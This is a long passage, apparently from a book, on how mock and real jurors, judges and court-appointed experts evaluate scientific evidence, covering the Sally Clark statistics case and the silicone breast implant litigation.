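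*I Spy with My Little Eye* (McAuliff and Duckworth, 2010) describes an experiment that McAuliff, Kovera and Nuñez published in 2009. Community members considered a sexual harassment case much like the one Kovera and McAuliff had given to judges. The expert's study was either sound or had one of the same three flaws: no control group, a confound (a different woman interviewed each group of men) or an interviewer who knew which advertisements each man had seen.

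The jurors gave lower ratings to the study with no control group and to the expert who ran it. They rated the other two flawed studies about as highly as the sound one, and the flaws made no difference to their verdicts.

McAuliff and Duckworth found much the same in a criminal case. They gave 223 community members in southern California a 16-page summary of a child abuse trial. The defence expert's study of how suggestive questions affect children's memory was either sound or had one of the same three flaws. Only the version with no control group received lower ratings. With about 56 people reading each version, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more, so the other flaws may have had a small effect on jurors. Jurors also did not use publication sensibly as a substitute for judging the study. When the study had no control group, those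 who read that a journal had published it thought the defendant more likely to be guilty, although publication should have helped the defence.

Jurors probably notice a missing control group more easily than the confound because everyday reasoning also depends on comparison. To spot the confound, they must realize that who interviewed whom could explain the result.

Jurors who cannot follow expert testimony may rely on the expert's credentials instead. Cooper, Bennett and Sukel tested this in *Complex scientific testimony* (1996). Mock jurors watched a videotaped trial in which two scientists disagreed over whether PCBs, the chemicals in Robert Joiner's case, could have caused a worker's illness. The researchers varied the complexity of the testimony and the strength of the expert's credentials. Strong credentials made the expert more persuasive only when the testimony was highly complex.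 When it was simpler, jurors relied mainly on what the expert said.

It is reasonable for jurors to rely on an expert's credentials when they cannot follow the testimony, but this means that credentials have the most influence when jurors are least able to notice that a distinguished witness is wrong. It also gives a lawyer with a weak study and a famous expert a reason to keep the testimony complicated.

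Stronger signs of expertise do not always make testimony much more persuasive. In *Differences in Expert Witness Knowledge* (2015), 136 psychology students watched a five-minute video of a death-penalty hearing in which an expert predicted, as the psychiatrists in *Barefoot* had, that the defendant would be violent again. Students who saw a version with stronger displays of knowledge and credentials rated the expert as more knowledgeable, but they were not significantly more likely to accept the prediction. Students rated the less knowledgeable expert as more likeable. However, even that expert scored about 36 out of 50 for knowledge, so the experiment is weak evidence of how jurors would treat an expert who plainly lacked knowledge.

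Forensic science is harder for jurors to weigh because an experienced examiner may be using an inaccurate method. An examiner may have compared bite marks for thirty years without anyone having measured how often such comparisons are wrong. In *Science, Technology, or the Expert Witness* (2016), Koehler, Schweitzer and colleagues tested how jurors respond to such evidence, first in an online experiment and then in a more realistic simulation with actual jurors and other adults eligible for jury service. In both, the examiner's background and experience strongly affected how much weight people gave the evidence. Whether anyone had scientifically tested the method had some effect online but none in the realistic simulation.

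The president's science advisers recommended nearly the opposite, which was to rely on measured error rates. An examiner who never learns which matches were wrong could repeat the same mistake for a whole career.

*Study of Juror Judgments* (Martin and Moore, 2018) summarises Schweitzer's experiments with videotaped trials and jury deliberation. The examiner's experience influenced jurors' opinions more than validation did, but did not seem to affect whether juries convicted. In another experiment, the examiner admitted that the analysis might contain errors, which reduced the value jurors gave to bite marks but made fingerprint analysis seem more credible. Schweitzer suspected that jurors already trusted fingerprints, and people who trust a method may hear an admission of error as a sign of honesty. If so, testimony about error rates may do least to correct jurors who already trust a method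 too much.

A recent experiment suggests that jurors need to do more than notice a study's quality. Wiechert, de Groot and colleagues (2026), in *How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements*, gave short criminal cases to 180 laypeople and 180 people with doctorates. In each case, a defence lawyer cited a memory study that cast doubt on the evidence against the suspect. The study had either about 10 participants or about 1,000. For some participants, the researchers also varied whether it was an original study, a replication (a repeat of earlier work) or a meta-analysis (a pooling of results from many studies).

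In two experiments, laypeople trusted large studies more than small ones, by 68 points to 53 on a 100-point scale in one and by 65 to 54 in the other. They were right to, since a survey of 10 people can easily be off by 30 percentage points, while a survey of 1,000 is usually within 3. People with doctorates distinguished more sharply between large and small studies, and unlike laypeople, they also trusted replications and meta-analyses more than original studies. But neither group's ratings of guilt depended on the quality of the research, and the average ratings stayed close to the middle of the scale.

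The researchers conclude that recognising good research may not affect decisions. A more charitable explanation is that jurors could fully believe a study showing that suggestive questions can distort children's memories and still be unsure whether this child's account was true, because the study does not show that such questions distorted this child's memory. Similarly, a juror who accepts that a chemical can cause lymphoma may doubt that it caused Hardeman's.

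### Cross-examination and opposing experts

The Supreme Court in *Daubert* named cross-examination and opposing evidence as the usual remedies for shaky testimony. In 2008, Levett and Kovera tested opposing evidence in an experiment that Hans describes. Community members read about a trial in which the defence expert's research was either good or poor. Some read no reply from the prosecution, while others read testimony from an opposing expert who either addressed the research methods or did not.

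Jurors who heard from an opposing expert were more likely to convict, whether the defence expert's research was good or poor and whether or not the opposing expert discussed methods. They became more sceptical of expert testimony in general but no better at telling good research from bad when reaching a verdict. They rated the good research somewhat higher, but according to McAuliff and Duckworth they did so only when the opposing expert had criticised the methods, and even then the difference was only marginally significant.

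The result is troubling because a party that consults enough experts can often find one who disagrees with a sound study. If the presence of a second expert is enough to weaken the first expert's testimony, a party with a poor case benefits from calling almost anyone with suitable qualifications. The experiment may exaggerate the problem, since these jurors read a transcript and did not deliberate. Real jurors could discuss which expert had given better reasons.

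Later experiments with forensic evidence show that an opposing expert can have a large effect. Hans cites work by Gregory Mitchell and Brandon Garrett in which a defence expert cancelled the effect of fingerprint evidence, either by saying that the print was too poor to judge or by saying that it excluded the defendant. An expert who discussed the method and its error rates had less effect. In a 2024 study, a defence witness who explained the limits of firearms comparison did reduce the impact of the prosecution's examiner. But to establish that jurors are sensitive to the quality of evidence, researchers would also have to show that the defence witness weakened poor evidence more than good evidence.

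Experiments on cross-examination have had mixed results. In one early study with university students, cross-examination did not make jurors more sensitive to the quality of an expert's research. Two later studies, including *Cross-examination educates jurors about missing control groups in scientific evidence* (Austin and Kovera, 2015), found that it could teach jurors about missing control groups.

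Chorn and Kovera then tested subtler flaws in the second part of their study of judges and attorneys. According to Palo Alto University, 192 mock jurors considered a psychologist's intelligence test, which was either sound or had one of the flaws that the judges had missed. In some trials, the psychologist explained these issues under cross-examination and directly admitted any weakness, which a real witness would rarely do. Even this did not help the jurors evaluate the test.

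Courts also limit what experts may say, to prevent overstatement. *Mock Jurors' Evaluation of Firearm Examiner Testimony* (Garrett and Scurich, 2020) varied how an examiner described a match between a bullet and the defendant's gun. Most of the cautious wordings changed neither verdicts nor jurors' estimates of the chance that the gun had fired the bullet. Only the weakest, that the examiner could not exclude the defendant's gun, reduced both. Cross-examination did not affect the results. If real jurors respond in the same way, many of the limits judges now place on firearms examiners will have little effect. Maryland's highest court has nonetheless ordered a new trial over such a difference in wording.

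In *Individual versus group decision making*, Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene (2017) recruited 192 university students and had them deliberate in 32 juries of six. Each jury heard a case in which a worker claimed that PCBs had given him colon cancer. One side's expert had run a sound study on rats, and the other side's had run a poor one with no control group and unrealistic doses. The researchers varied which side had the better study and gave the two experts similar credentials and fees, so jurors could pick the right side only by judging the science.

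In every trial, lawyers questioned both experts about their credentials, fees and past testimony. In half of the trials, the lawyer also exposed the flaws in the poor study. The jurors rated each expert's credibility from 1 to 6 before and after deliberating:

| | Expert with sound study, before | After | Expert with poor study, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer exposed the flaws | 4.5 | 5.1 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
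| Lawyer did not expose them | 4.6 | 4.8 | 4.9 | 4.4 |

When the lawyer had exposed the flaws, jurors found the better expert more credible after deliberating and the worse one less credible. This shows sensitivity to the quality of the testimony, since sceptical jurors would have marked both experts down. When the lawyer had not exposed the flaws, jurors initially found the worse expert slightly more credible, and after deliberating they found the better expert only slightly more credible.

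The verdicts were less encouraging, as only 13 of the 32 juries unanimously reached the verdict that matched the sound study. About a fifth had not agreed when their half hour ran out, so roughly as many juries reached the wrong verdict as the right one.

Salerno and colleagues coded 1,642 comments that the student jurors made about the experts. They found that 80 per cent concerned the content of the testimony and 14 per cent concerned matters such as fees and credentials. Juries that commented more on fees, credentials and similar matters were more likely to reach the right verdict. The researchers suggest that jurors who already favoured the sound study used these arguments to persuade others whom the science had not convinced. However, the statistical evidence was borderline and there were only 32 juries. In a real trial, the expert with the better study may also charge the higher fee,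 and the same arguments would then favour the wrong side.

Together, these experiments suggest that a lawyer can teach jurors to notice an obvious flaw in a study, such as the lack of a control group, particularly if they can compare the study with a sound one. Nobody has shown that this works for subtle flaws during a trial.

### One in 73 million

Sally Clark, an English solicitor, lost two baby sons, Christopher in December 1996 and Harry in January 1998. Prosecutors charged her with murdering both. At her trial in 1999 the paediatrician Roy Meadow testified about the chance of cot death, the sudden death of a baby for which doctors can find no cause. For a family like the Clarks, who were well off and did not smoke, he gave the chance of one such death as 1 in 8,543. He then squared this to find the chance of two:

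1/8,543 × 1/8,543 = 1/72,982,849, or about 1 in 73 million

He told the jurors that this would happen about once in a hundred years. They convicted her by ten votes to two.

At Sally Clark's trial in 1999, Roy Meadow squared 1 in 8,543, the estimated chance of one cot death in a family like hers, to get a chance of about 1 in 73 million for two. Any juror could have checked the multiplication, which is correct. But the chance of two events is the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of the second given that the first has happened, so squaring works only if one cot death in a family leaves the risk of another unchanged. Brothers share genes and usually a home, so whatever made the first baby vulnerable may affect the second. If one death made a second ten times as likely, the chance of two would be about 1 in 7.3 million.

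Even a correct figure would have described how rarely a family loses two babies to cot death, not the chance that Clark was innocent. The jurors already knew that two babies had died. They had to decide whether cot death or murder was the more likely explanation, and mothers very rarely murder two babies either.

Imagine 73 million families like the Clarks, each with two babies, and suppose that in two of these families the mother murders both. That figure is invented. Leaving aside families where one baby dies naturally and the other does not, the proportion of bereaved mothers who are innocent depends on how much one cot death raises the risk of another:

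| Risk of a second cot death after a first | Families with two cot deaths | Families with two murders | Share of these mothers who are innocent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1 | 2 | 33% |
| 5 times as high | 5 | 2 | 71% |
| 10 times as high | 10 | 2 | 83% |

Even under Meadow's assumption, a third of the mothers in this example would be innocent, rather than one in 73 million. Other evidence, such as signs of injury, could raise or lower the probability that a particular mother is innocent.

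The prosecutor's fallacy is to confuse the probability that an innocent person would match the evidence with the probability that a person who matches is innocent. Hans explains it with DNA evidence. If 1 per cent of the population would match a sample from a crime scene, people tend to conclude that a defendant who matches is 99 per cent likely to be guilty. But if 10,000 people could have committed the crime, about 100 innocent people would match as well as the culprit, so on the match alone the defendant is about 1 per cent likely to be guilty. The match still reduces the suspects from 10,000 to about 101, which could be decisive when combined with a motive and an opportunity. Defence lawyers can make the opposite mistake and argue that the match is worthless because so many others share it.

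The Court of Appeal upheld Clark's conviction in 2000. The Royal Statistical Society publicly objected to Meadow's figure in 2001. The court freed Clark in 2003 because a pathologist had not disclosed test results that showed bacteria in Harry's body. The judges added that the statistic would probably have been reason enough to overturn the verdict if the parties had fully argued the point. English law generally forbids jurors to reveal their deliberations, so nobody can say how much the figure influenced them.

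The calculation may have influenced the jurors because they heard it from an eminent doctor and could not have known that it rested on a false assumption unless someone had explained this clearly. Cross-examination about his qualifications would have made him look more reliable.

### Judges and juries compared

In the experiments, researchers compare jurors' conclusions with a correct answer built into the case. Real trials rarely have such an answer, so researchers have instead asked trial judges what verdict they would have reached.

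In *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel compared judges' and juries' verdicts in more than 3,500 American criminal trials from the 1950s. Judges agreed with the jury in 78 per cent of the trials, and Valerie Hans reports the same figure for civil cases. In *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (2005), Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues repeated the comparison for more than 300 serious criminal trials in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, D.C. Judges and juries agreed in just over 70 per cent, which the researchers consider essentially the same rate.

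When judge and jury disagreed in criminal cases, the jury was overwhelmingly the more lenient, usually acquitting where the judge would have convicted (Farrell and Givelber 2010, *Liberation Reconsidered*). Kalven and Zeisel thought that close evidence freed jurors to follow their own values. Eisenberg and colleagues found that judges seemed to need less evidence than juries to convict, except where the judge thought the prosecution's case was weak.

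Hans finds these studies reassuring about scientific evidence, because judges and juries disagreed no more often in complex trials than in simple ones. If jurors often failed to understand difficult evidence, they would probably disagree with the judge more often when the evidence was difficult. Eisenberg and colleagues asked both judges and jurors how complex each case was, and found little evidence that complexity explained the disagreements.

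This shows that jurors do not do much worse than judges, but not that they do well. Whenever the two disagree, at least one of them is wrong, assuming that each case has one correct verdict. An agreement rate of 78 per cent therefore means that judges and juries are right at most 89 per cent of the time on average. If they make mistakes independently and are equally accurate, their accuracy *p* satisfies:

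agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

If judge and jury are equally accurate and make their mistakes independently, 78 per cent agreement implies that each is right about 87 per cent of the time. But if the same confident expert misleads both, they will agree on the wrong verdict. Experiments on judges found that they miss many of the flaws that jurors miss, so shared mistakes are likely in the cases where expert evidence is poor. Judges and juries also agree partly because most defendants are convicted. If judges convicted 80 per cent of defendants and juries 70 per cent, each choosing at random, they would still agree 62 per cent of the time.

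A criminal trial may also be complex without involving science, because it has several defendants or a long list of charges. The comparison would be more informative if researchers could look separately at trials in which experts contradicted each other.

### Real juries at work

Arizona allowed researchers to videotape the deliberations of fifty real civil juries. The state also lets jurors submit written questions to witnesses, so Shari Diamond and her colleagues could see what jurors wanted to know. Hans reports that jurors submitted 257 questions to experts. Only about 15 of these (5.8 per cent) concerned an expert's credentials or experience. A third of all the questions were about causation, and others asked what the expert's conclusions rested on. In the deliberations, jurors who seemed to have the best grasp of the evidence explained it to the others and tended to have the most influence.

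The recordings show that jurors take the substance of expert testimony seriously, but not whether they reached the right conclusions about it. Salerno's students also talked mainly about the substance, and they often chose the weaker study. But the Arizona jurors could ask questions when they did not understand an expert, which mock jurors can almost never do.

Richard Lempert studied thirteen complex trials that scholars or journalists had examined closely, including the trade-secrets case whose chemistry baffled the jurors. He rated eleven of the verdicts as highly or moderately defensible. Hans stresses that the other two were due in large part to mistakes by people other than the jurors. In one, several workers with asbestosis, a lung disease caused by breathing asbestos, sued together. Their expert testified that the disease gets worse over time, and the jury awarded damages assuming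 that all of them would become as ill as the worst affected. The defence had called nobody to explain that the disease varies from person to person. In the other, about polluted groundwater, jurors asked the judge to explain a question on the verdict form, received a confusing answer, and gave inconsistent responses that led to the verdict being overturned.

Lempert's ratings are one scholar's judgement of a small set of cases, and "defensible" is a lower standard than "correct". Still, the asbestos case shows why the opposing expert matters despite Levett and Kovera's results, because the jurors could not have worked out for themselves that asbestosis does not always become severe.

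### How far volunteers stand in for juries

Critics of mock-jury experiments say that people who read a transcript for half an hour and make a decision that affects nobody do not behave like jurors. *3D-printed models in the courtroom*, a study of how mock jurors react to printed copies of human bones, acknowledges that reading a transcript is vastly different from hearing evidence live over days or months. *Intimate partner rape* used a videotaped reconstruction for realism but still had to shorten the trial considerably.

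Many of the experiments also omit deliberation, which seems to help jurors understand the evidence. In a study by Hans and her colleagues, mock jurors watched an hour-long trial with conflicting experts on mitochondrial DNA, a form of DNA inherited from the mother. The researchers tested the jurors' understanding before and after deliberation. Jurors with less formal education understood the evidence less well at first and gained the most from the discussion.

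More realistic studies do not always find that jurors evaluate evidence better. Koehler and colleagues found that whether a method had been scientifically tested mattered to people online but not to those in the realistic simulation. Palo Alto University also reports evidence that mock jurors are less critical of research presented in a trial than of research they read about elsewhere, perhaps because they assume that a judge would not have admitted bad science. Real jurors have more reason than volunteers to assume this.

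The experiments are good evidence that laypeople find certain flaws hard to see, since jurors would not learn what a confound is in a real courtroom. They are weaker evidence about how often juries reach wrong verdicts, because jurors also hear from other witnesses and may decide a case without relying on the disputed science.

Some researchers hope to use language models in place of volunteers on mock juries. Harrington and Stillwell (2026) describe the risks of doing so. Simulated juries would be cheap enough for researchers to test hundreds of versions of a trial, but researchers would first have to show that these juries make the same mistakes as people.

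Researchers have only begun to test how jurors treat evidence from AI. *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials* used Japan's system, in which laypeople and professional judges decide both verdict and sentence together. Participants chose between prison and a suspended sentence after a judge recommended one and an AI the other. The experiment tests whose advice people prefer, rather than whether they can tell a reliable system from an unreliable one. In Britain, PROBabLE Futures, a research project on AI in policing and the courts, is designing mock trials to test how AI evidence should be presented. Its preparatory discussions suggested that jurors may need to ask whether the process was sound and properly documented more than whether the algorithm is accurate. Because mock jurors rely heavily on a human examiner's experience, the researchers would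 do well to test whether jurors who learn an algorithm's error rate use it.

### What helps

In the mitochondrial DNA experiment, Hans and her colleagues tested four changes to trial procedure that might make jurors more sensitive. Some jurors could take notes, some could ask the experts questions, some received a notebook with the experts' slides and a glossary, and some received a checklist that guided them through the decision. The notebooks and checklists improved understanding. Taking notes and asking questions did not, although other studies have often found that they help. The trial lasted only an hour and had two experts, so jurors had little to forget. Notes should matter more in a trial that lasts several weeks.

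Letting jurors ask questions is the most promising of these, even though the experiment did not support it. Jurors can tell which step in an argument they have failed to follow, while a lawyer cannot. A juror at Clark's trial might have asked whether two deaths in one family are independent. But jurors can ask only about problems they suspect, and few would think to ask whether an interviewer had known what result to expect.

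Judges could also schedule opposing experts one after the other, as Diamond has proposed, instead of days or weeks apart. Salerno's jurors did best when they could compare a sound study with a flawed one whose faults a lawyer had just explained. This change would take few resources, but it would interrupt the order in which each side wants to present its case.

The way experts present numbers also affects how jurors weigh them. According to Hans, people find a probability of .001 more impressive than a chance of 1 in 1,000, although they are equal. Such differences have more effect on people who are less comfortable with numbers. Hans and her colleagues recommend tables that show jurors how to combine a match with other evidence. A table that counted innocent and guilty mothers would have made Meadow's mistake much easier to see.

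Teaching jurors definitions is probably not enough. Wiechert and colleagues gave participants a glossary of research terms and made them answer questions about it correctly before continuing, but laypeople still trusted a meta-analysis no more than a single study. In a few studies, longer tutorials have done better at teaching statistical ideas and how scientists establish causes. A small study found that the Federal Judicial Center's video about patents for jurors in patent trials greatly increased their knowledge, but some patent lawyers objected that it favoured the patent office's point of view. A tutorial on epidemiology for a Roundup trial would face the same objection as the climate chapter in the judges' manual, since each side would want to approve its author.

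Courts could also choose better-educated jurors, as English and American courts once did with special juries. Education improves understanding of scientific evidence, but Hans advises against special juries, partly because knowledgeable people can be skilled at defending what they already believe. In one study, people who knew more about science were more biased when they evaluated information about climate change. A jury of specialists would also exclude most of the community. Hans prefers diverse juries of twelve whose verdicts must be unanimous. Most federal civil juries have about eight members and many state ones have six, so courts could improve the odds of including someone who understands a control group by adding jurors. If 60 per cent of adults do, a jury of six chosen at random would already include at least one such person more than 99 per cent of the time, but for an idea that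 only 10 per cent understand, the chance rises from 47 per cent with six jurors to 72 per cent with twelve.

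## Experts chosen by the court

Another way to help factfinders is to change who chooses the experts, as Learned Hand proposed in the paper that set out the expert paradox. He wanted a board of experts, or a single expert, called by neither side, to advise jurors on general truths they could not judge for themselves. The jurors would still decide the facts. In the 1620 case about the late birth, a board would have replaced the physicians. Hand thought the practice of letting each side call its own experts was "an anomaly fertile of much practical inconvenience". *Counsel Courts Keep* (Hartman and Krevans 2013), a study of neutral experts in patent cases, opens with his remark that the only question is how the law can best use expert knowledge.

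An expert appointed by the judge was not hired for agreeing with one side, and has no client to start favouring during the case. But the judge still has to choose the expert, and may be unable to tell which candidates are competent.

Courts now use four arrangements that borrow something from Hand's idea:

- **Court-appointed expert.** Under Federal Rule of Evidence 706, an American judge may appoint an expert who agrees to serve. The expert must tell both sides the findings, and either side may question the expert under oath before trial, call the expert as a witness and cross-examine. The parties may still call their own experts.
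- **Technical adviser.** The judge consults an expert in much the same way as a law clerk, in the comparison made by *Scientists as Experts Serving the Court*. An adviser does not testify, so the parties usually have no right to cross-examine.
- **Single joint expert.** An English judge can direct the parties in a civil case to share one expert, whom both sides instruct and normally both pay.
- **Concurrent evidence.** Each side keeps its own expert, but the experts give evidence together in a discussion that the judge leads. Australian courts developed the practice and English courts later adopted it.

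Federal Rule 706 lets the judge decide whether to tell jurors that the court chose the expert. In most civil cases the parties pay the expert, in shares that the judge sets (*2012 US Code*, 2012). Public funds pay for experts in criminal cases and in disputes over land that the government has taken. Some states are warier of court-chosen experts. Under the Tennessee Courts' *Rule 706*, judges generally may not select their own experts on questions that a jury will decide.

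### Why judges rarely appoint experts

Federal judges have had clear authority to appoint experts since 1975 but seldom use it. To find out why, Cecil and Willging sent a questionnaire to all 537 active federal trial judges for *Court-Appointed Experts* (1993). Of the 431 who replied, 86, or 20 per cent, had appointed an expert under Rule 706. About half of the 86 had done so only once, and only four had done so ten times or more. Together they had made roughly 225 appointments, mostly of doctors in injury cases, engineers in patent and trade-secret cases, and accountants in commercial cases.

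Judges did not object to the idea itself. Of those who answered the question, 87 per cent thought a court-appointed expert could be helpful in some cases. Cecil and Willging asked 81 judges why appointments were so rare, and many gave more than one reason:

| Reason | Judges who gave it |
|---|---|
| Few cases need such unusual help | 50 |
| Respect for the adversarial system | 39 |
| Difficulty finding a suitable neutral expert | 14 |
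| Difficulty getting the expert paid | 14 |
| The judge saw the need too late | 13 |
| Judges do not know the procedure | 11 |

Lawyers seldom ask for a neutral expert. In 54 of 61 cases the judge suggested one, often having learned only just before trial that the parties' experts disagreed about everything. A judge sitting alone can postpone the rest of the trial while an expert prepares a report, but it is rarely practical to send a jury home for two months.

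Judges who appointed an expert usually had one of two problems. In 27 of the 45 cases described by judges who had made a single appointment, both sides had experts, who often contradicted each other completely. In another 13, at least one side had no expert, typically because it could not afford one. A court-appointed expert can therefore help when one side's expert would otherwise be unopposed, but someone other than the party who could not afford an expert has to pay.

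One judge had to decide whether a school for children with multiple disabilities could safely stand on a site that might lie on a seismic fault. Distinguished experts had disagreed bitterly. The judge could have ruled against the school's opponents because they had the burden of proof, but the other side had denied them access for tests that might have proved their case. Instead, he reopened the trial and appointed an expert, who recommended specific tests that ruled out the danger, and the judge allowed the construction. The expert did more than choose between the two sides' opinions, because the tests produced evidence that neither side had.

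Cecil and Willging also asked judges whether the court had resolved the disputed issue in line with the expert's advice. Judges said it had in 51 of 58 cases and had not in two. In the other five, the expert had only explained the technical issues, or the judge had combined the expert's information with other evidence.

Careful judges would agree with neutral experts this closely too, so the agreement does not prove excessive deference. Suppose the parties' experts cancel each other out, leaving the judge at even odds, and the neutral expert is right 80 per cent of the time. The neutral's opinion moves the odds to 4 to 1, so the judge should follow it every time, and will be wrong in one case out of five. The judge should overrule the neutral only if the other evidence is strong. If that evidence favours the opposite conclusion by 9 to 1, the neutral's opinion reduces the odds to 2.25 to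 1, and the judge should still reject it. Judges appoint experts mainly when the other evidence is not that strong. The survey shows that the choice of expert very often settles the issue, but not whether the experts were right.

### The silicone breast implant cases

In the 1990s thousands of American women sued the makers of silicone gel breast implants. They said that silicone had escaped into their bodies and caused connective tissue diseases such as lupus, or an "atypical" disease whose symptoms are common in the general population. In June 1992 a panel of federal judges sent the federal lawsuits to Sam Pointer, a judge in Alabama, to manage until they were ready for trial. He had received more than 27,000 by October 1999.

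Two judges in this litigation appointed groups of neutral scientists. Hooper, Cecil and Willging compared the two groups for the Federal Judicial Center in *Neutral Science Panels* (2001). They interviewed most of the people involved and attended some of the hearings before Judge Pointer.

#### Judge Jones's advisers

In January 1996 Pointer returned about 70 cases to Oregon for trial before Judge Robert Jones. The manufacturers filed 25 motions to exclude the women's experts. Jones decided them by a process he believed was unique in the federal courts, which he explains in *Hall v. Baxter Healthcare Corp* (1996). He wanted private advice on whether to admit the testimony, so he appointed technical advisers instead of witnesses under Rule 706.

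He asked Richard Jones, a retired professor of biochemistry and his own first cousin, to find them. The judge saw no difficulty in the relationship, and no lawyer objected. Richard Jones began with about 75 names and cut them to 31, but filling even a few places was hard:

- **Epidemiology.** The first choice withdrew after it emerged that he or she had proposed research on silicone and had reviewed studies for a course taught by one of the women's lawyers. Merwyn Greenlick, who had been helping to screen the candidates, took the place.
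- **Rheumatology, the study of joint and connective tissue disease.** Most of Oregon's rheumatologists had endorsed a newspaper article denying that implants cause disease, which ruled them out. Robert Wilkens came from Seattle.
- **Immunology.** Mary Stenzel-Poore was reluctant to face cross-examination. She agreed to serve after the judge told her that he did not plan a hearing where lawyers would question the advisers.
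- **Toxicology.** No local toxicologist was able and willing to serve. The judge appointed a chemist, Ronald McClard, after the main hearing had ended.

That hearing lasted four days in August 1996. The two sides' experts testified subject by subject, and the lawyers, the judge and the advisers questioned them. The women's lawyers then asked for some of the safeguards in Rule 706. Jones agreed to give the advisers written instructions, communicate with them on the record and let the lawyers question them briefly, so Stenzel-Poore had to answer questions after all.

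He instructed the advisers to assess whether each expert's opinion rested on sound reasoning and reliable data, and whether the methods and data supported the conclusion. He also asked what other evidence could justify a finding of causation if population studies were missing or inconclusive, and whether studies of recognised diseases were of much use in understanding an atypical one. The advisers struggled with the distinction between methods and conclusions, which lawyers had taken from *Daubert*, because scientists consider a sound method applied badly to be a bad method. The Supreme Court came close to that view a year later in *Joiner*.

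The advisers reported in September. The immunologist and the rheumatologist criticized the women's experts. The chemist thought the chemical studies had used appropriate methods but found some of the work poorly documented and "of clearly debatable value". Greenlick, the epidemiologist, generally thought that the women's epidemiologists had reasoned as people in his field do.

On 18 December Jones excluded all the testimony that implants cause disease throughout the body, including the epidemiology. One of his reasons was that none of the 16 population studies showed a relative risk high enough to prove causation under Oregon law, the same doubling rule that Kozinski had applied to Bendectin. Greenlick could therefore be right that the experts' methods were normal, even though their evidence fell short of the legal standard. Some of the women's lawyers still thought that Jones had ignored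 the one adviser who favoured them. In *Expert Advice on Silicone Implants*, Sanders and Kaye (1997) identified limitations in the advisers' reports and gaps between the reports and the judge's reasoning. They also pointed out that, because the ruling was so closely tied to these witnesses, other judges could reach a different result with different ones.

Jones postponed the effect of his ruling until a national panel of scientists had reported. The cases then settled, so no appeals court reviewed what he had done.

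#### Judge Pointer's national panel

One of the manufacturers had suggested a national panel in 1994, but Pointer had refused because he expected it to be expensive and the science to change. By 1996 the two sides had switched positions. Judges in Oregon and New York were looking for their own experts, and the women's lawyers feared that a series of local panels would overwhelm them. They asked Pointer for a single national panel, which one lawyer called "our last chance to keep the right to jury trials alive". Pointer agreed over the manufacturers' objections.

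Pointer wanted witnesses whose testimony any court could use, so he appointed them under Rule 706. Six people spent about six months finding four scientists, with about half of their time spent on conflicts of interest. They refused to consider anyone who had done research on implants or taken a public position, and they asked candidates to sign a form declaring no ties to the parties. One candidate, who had denied any conflict by telephone, declined to sign because a manufacturer had paid him or her a five-figure sum for testimony six months earlier. All four scientists eventually appointed had refused at least once.

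Pointer asked the panel whether the scientific literature gave a basis for concluding that implants cause disease, and whether reasonable scientists might disagree with its answer. The parties sent in more than 2,000 documents. In November 1998 the panel reported finding no association between implants and any of the connective tissue diseases, separately or together. The toxicologist thought most of the animal evidence supported this finding, and the immunologist and the rheumatologist found serious weaknesses in many of the studies that suggested a link.

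The lawyers then questioned the scientists under oath, first to learn the basis of the report and again, over eight days in April 1999, to record video testimony for future trials. During the earlier sessions the women's lawyers found that one panel member had raised money from the manufacturers for a conference unrelated to implants. The member had declared $5,000 from one company but not $500 from another. The second company had also paid the member $750 to attend a half-day meeting, and one of its foreign subsidiaries was funding work by a statistician who had helped with the report.

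The women's lawyers asked Pointer to remove the member and withdraw the whole report. He refused because he found that the contacts had not affected the work and that his own instructions had been unclear. He had deliberately let panel members deal with drug companies on other subjects, since a stricter rule would have excluded many of the best-qualified academics. But he let the lawyers cross-examine the member about the payments at length. The member considered the allegations scurrilous and had threatened to resign if anyone asked about them, but eventually answered every question.

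Pointer attributed the quarrel to a "cultural chasm" between scientists, who criticise research but consider it improper to attack the researcher, and lawyers, who expect people to be influenced by motives they are unaware of. The evidence favours the lawyers, since experiments on adversarial allegiance found that experts often fail to see their own bias. A panel member's sincere denial therefore could not prove impartiality. The sums were small, though, and the other three members had reached similar conclusions about their own fields.

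#### What the two panels cost and achieved

| | Judge Jones's advisers | Judge Pointer's panel |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | About 70 | About 27,000 |
| Task | Advise the judge on admissibility | Testify on whether implants cause disease |
| Questioning by the parties | Brief | Two rounds, the second lasting eight days |
| Time | About 4 months | More than 3 years |
| Cost of the experts and their selection | About $76,000 | About $940,000 |
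| Lawyers for the experts | None | At least $1.16 million |
| Who paid | The parties | The judiciary and the parties |

The national panel spent more on lawyers than on scientists, because Pointer appointed private counsel to advise the panel and represent its members when the parties questioned them. Editing the videos had cost another $165,000 by the end of 2000. Even so, the total was about $84 for each of the 27,000 cases, compared with nearly $1,100 per case in Oregon. A neutral panel is easiest to justify when thousands of cases depend on the same scientific question.

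The report had a large effect, even though Pointer had expected the videos to be the main product. Editors were still working on the videos in March 2001, by which time most of the cases had settled. According to Hooper and colleagues, Pointer thought the report had considerably changed the settlement negotiations. Claims for disease throughout the body lost most of their value, leaving claims for local injuries such as ruptured implants. Other judges cited the report when they excluded similar testimony. In one case a judge kept the panel's findings from the jury, which awarded $10 million, but the trial judge overturned the verdict for lack of reliable scientific evidence.

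Both groups of neutral experts also seem to have judged the science well. A committee of the Institute of Medicine, part of the National Academies, reviewed the evidence separately and published findings consistent with theirs in 1999. This agreement is better evidence of accuracy than courts usually get, although the committee read much the same studies.

### Is there a neutral expert to appoint?

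Bernard Goldstein argued for neutral experts on the grounds that lawyers pick their witnesses from the extremes of opinion, according to Oncology NEWS International. If 90 per cent of a field holds one view, an expert chosen at random will hold it nine times out of ten.

The advantage shrinks as the field becomes more divided. An appeal judge warned in *Scott v. Spanjer Bros* (1962) that a judge who did not know of the opposing schools in a field might appoint someone already committed to one of them. Appointing several experts helps only if the minority is small. The table shows how often most of a randomly chosen panel would hold the minority view:

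| Share of the field holding the minority view | 1 expert | Panel of 3 | Panel of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 3% | under 0.1% |
| 25% | 25% | 16% | 5% |
| 40% | 40% | 35% | 27% |

When 40 per cent of a field dissents, a randomly chosen panel of nine experts will still have a majority for the minority view more than a quarter of the time, and the court will receive that view as the neutral one. The court would do better to ask its experts how the field divides, which is roughly what Judge Pointer did when he asked whether reasonable scientists might disagree. An honest expert from either side should be able to answer that question.

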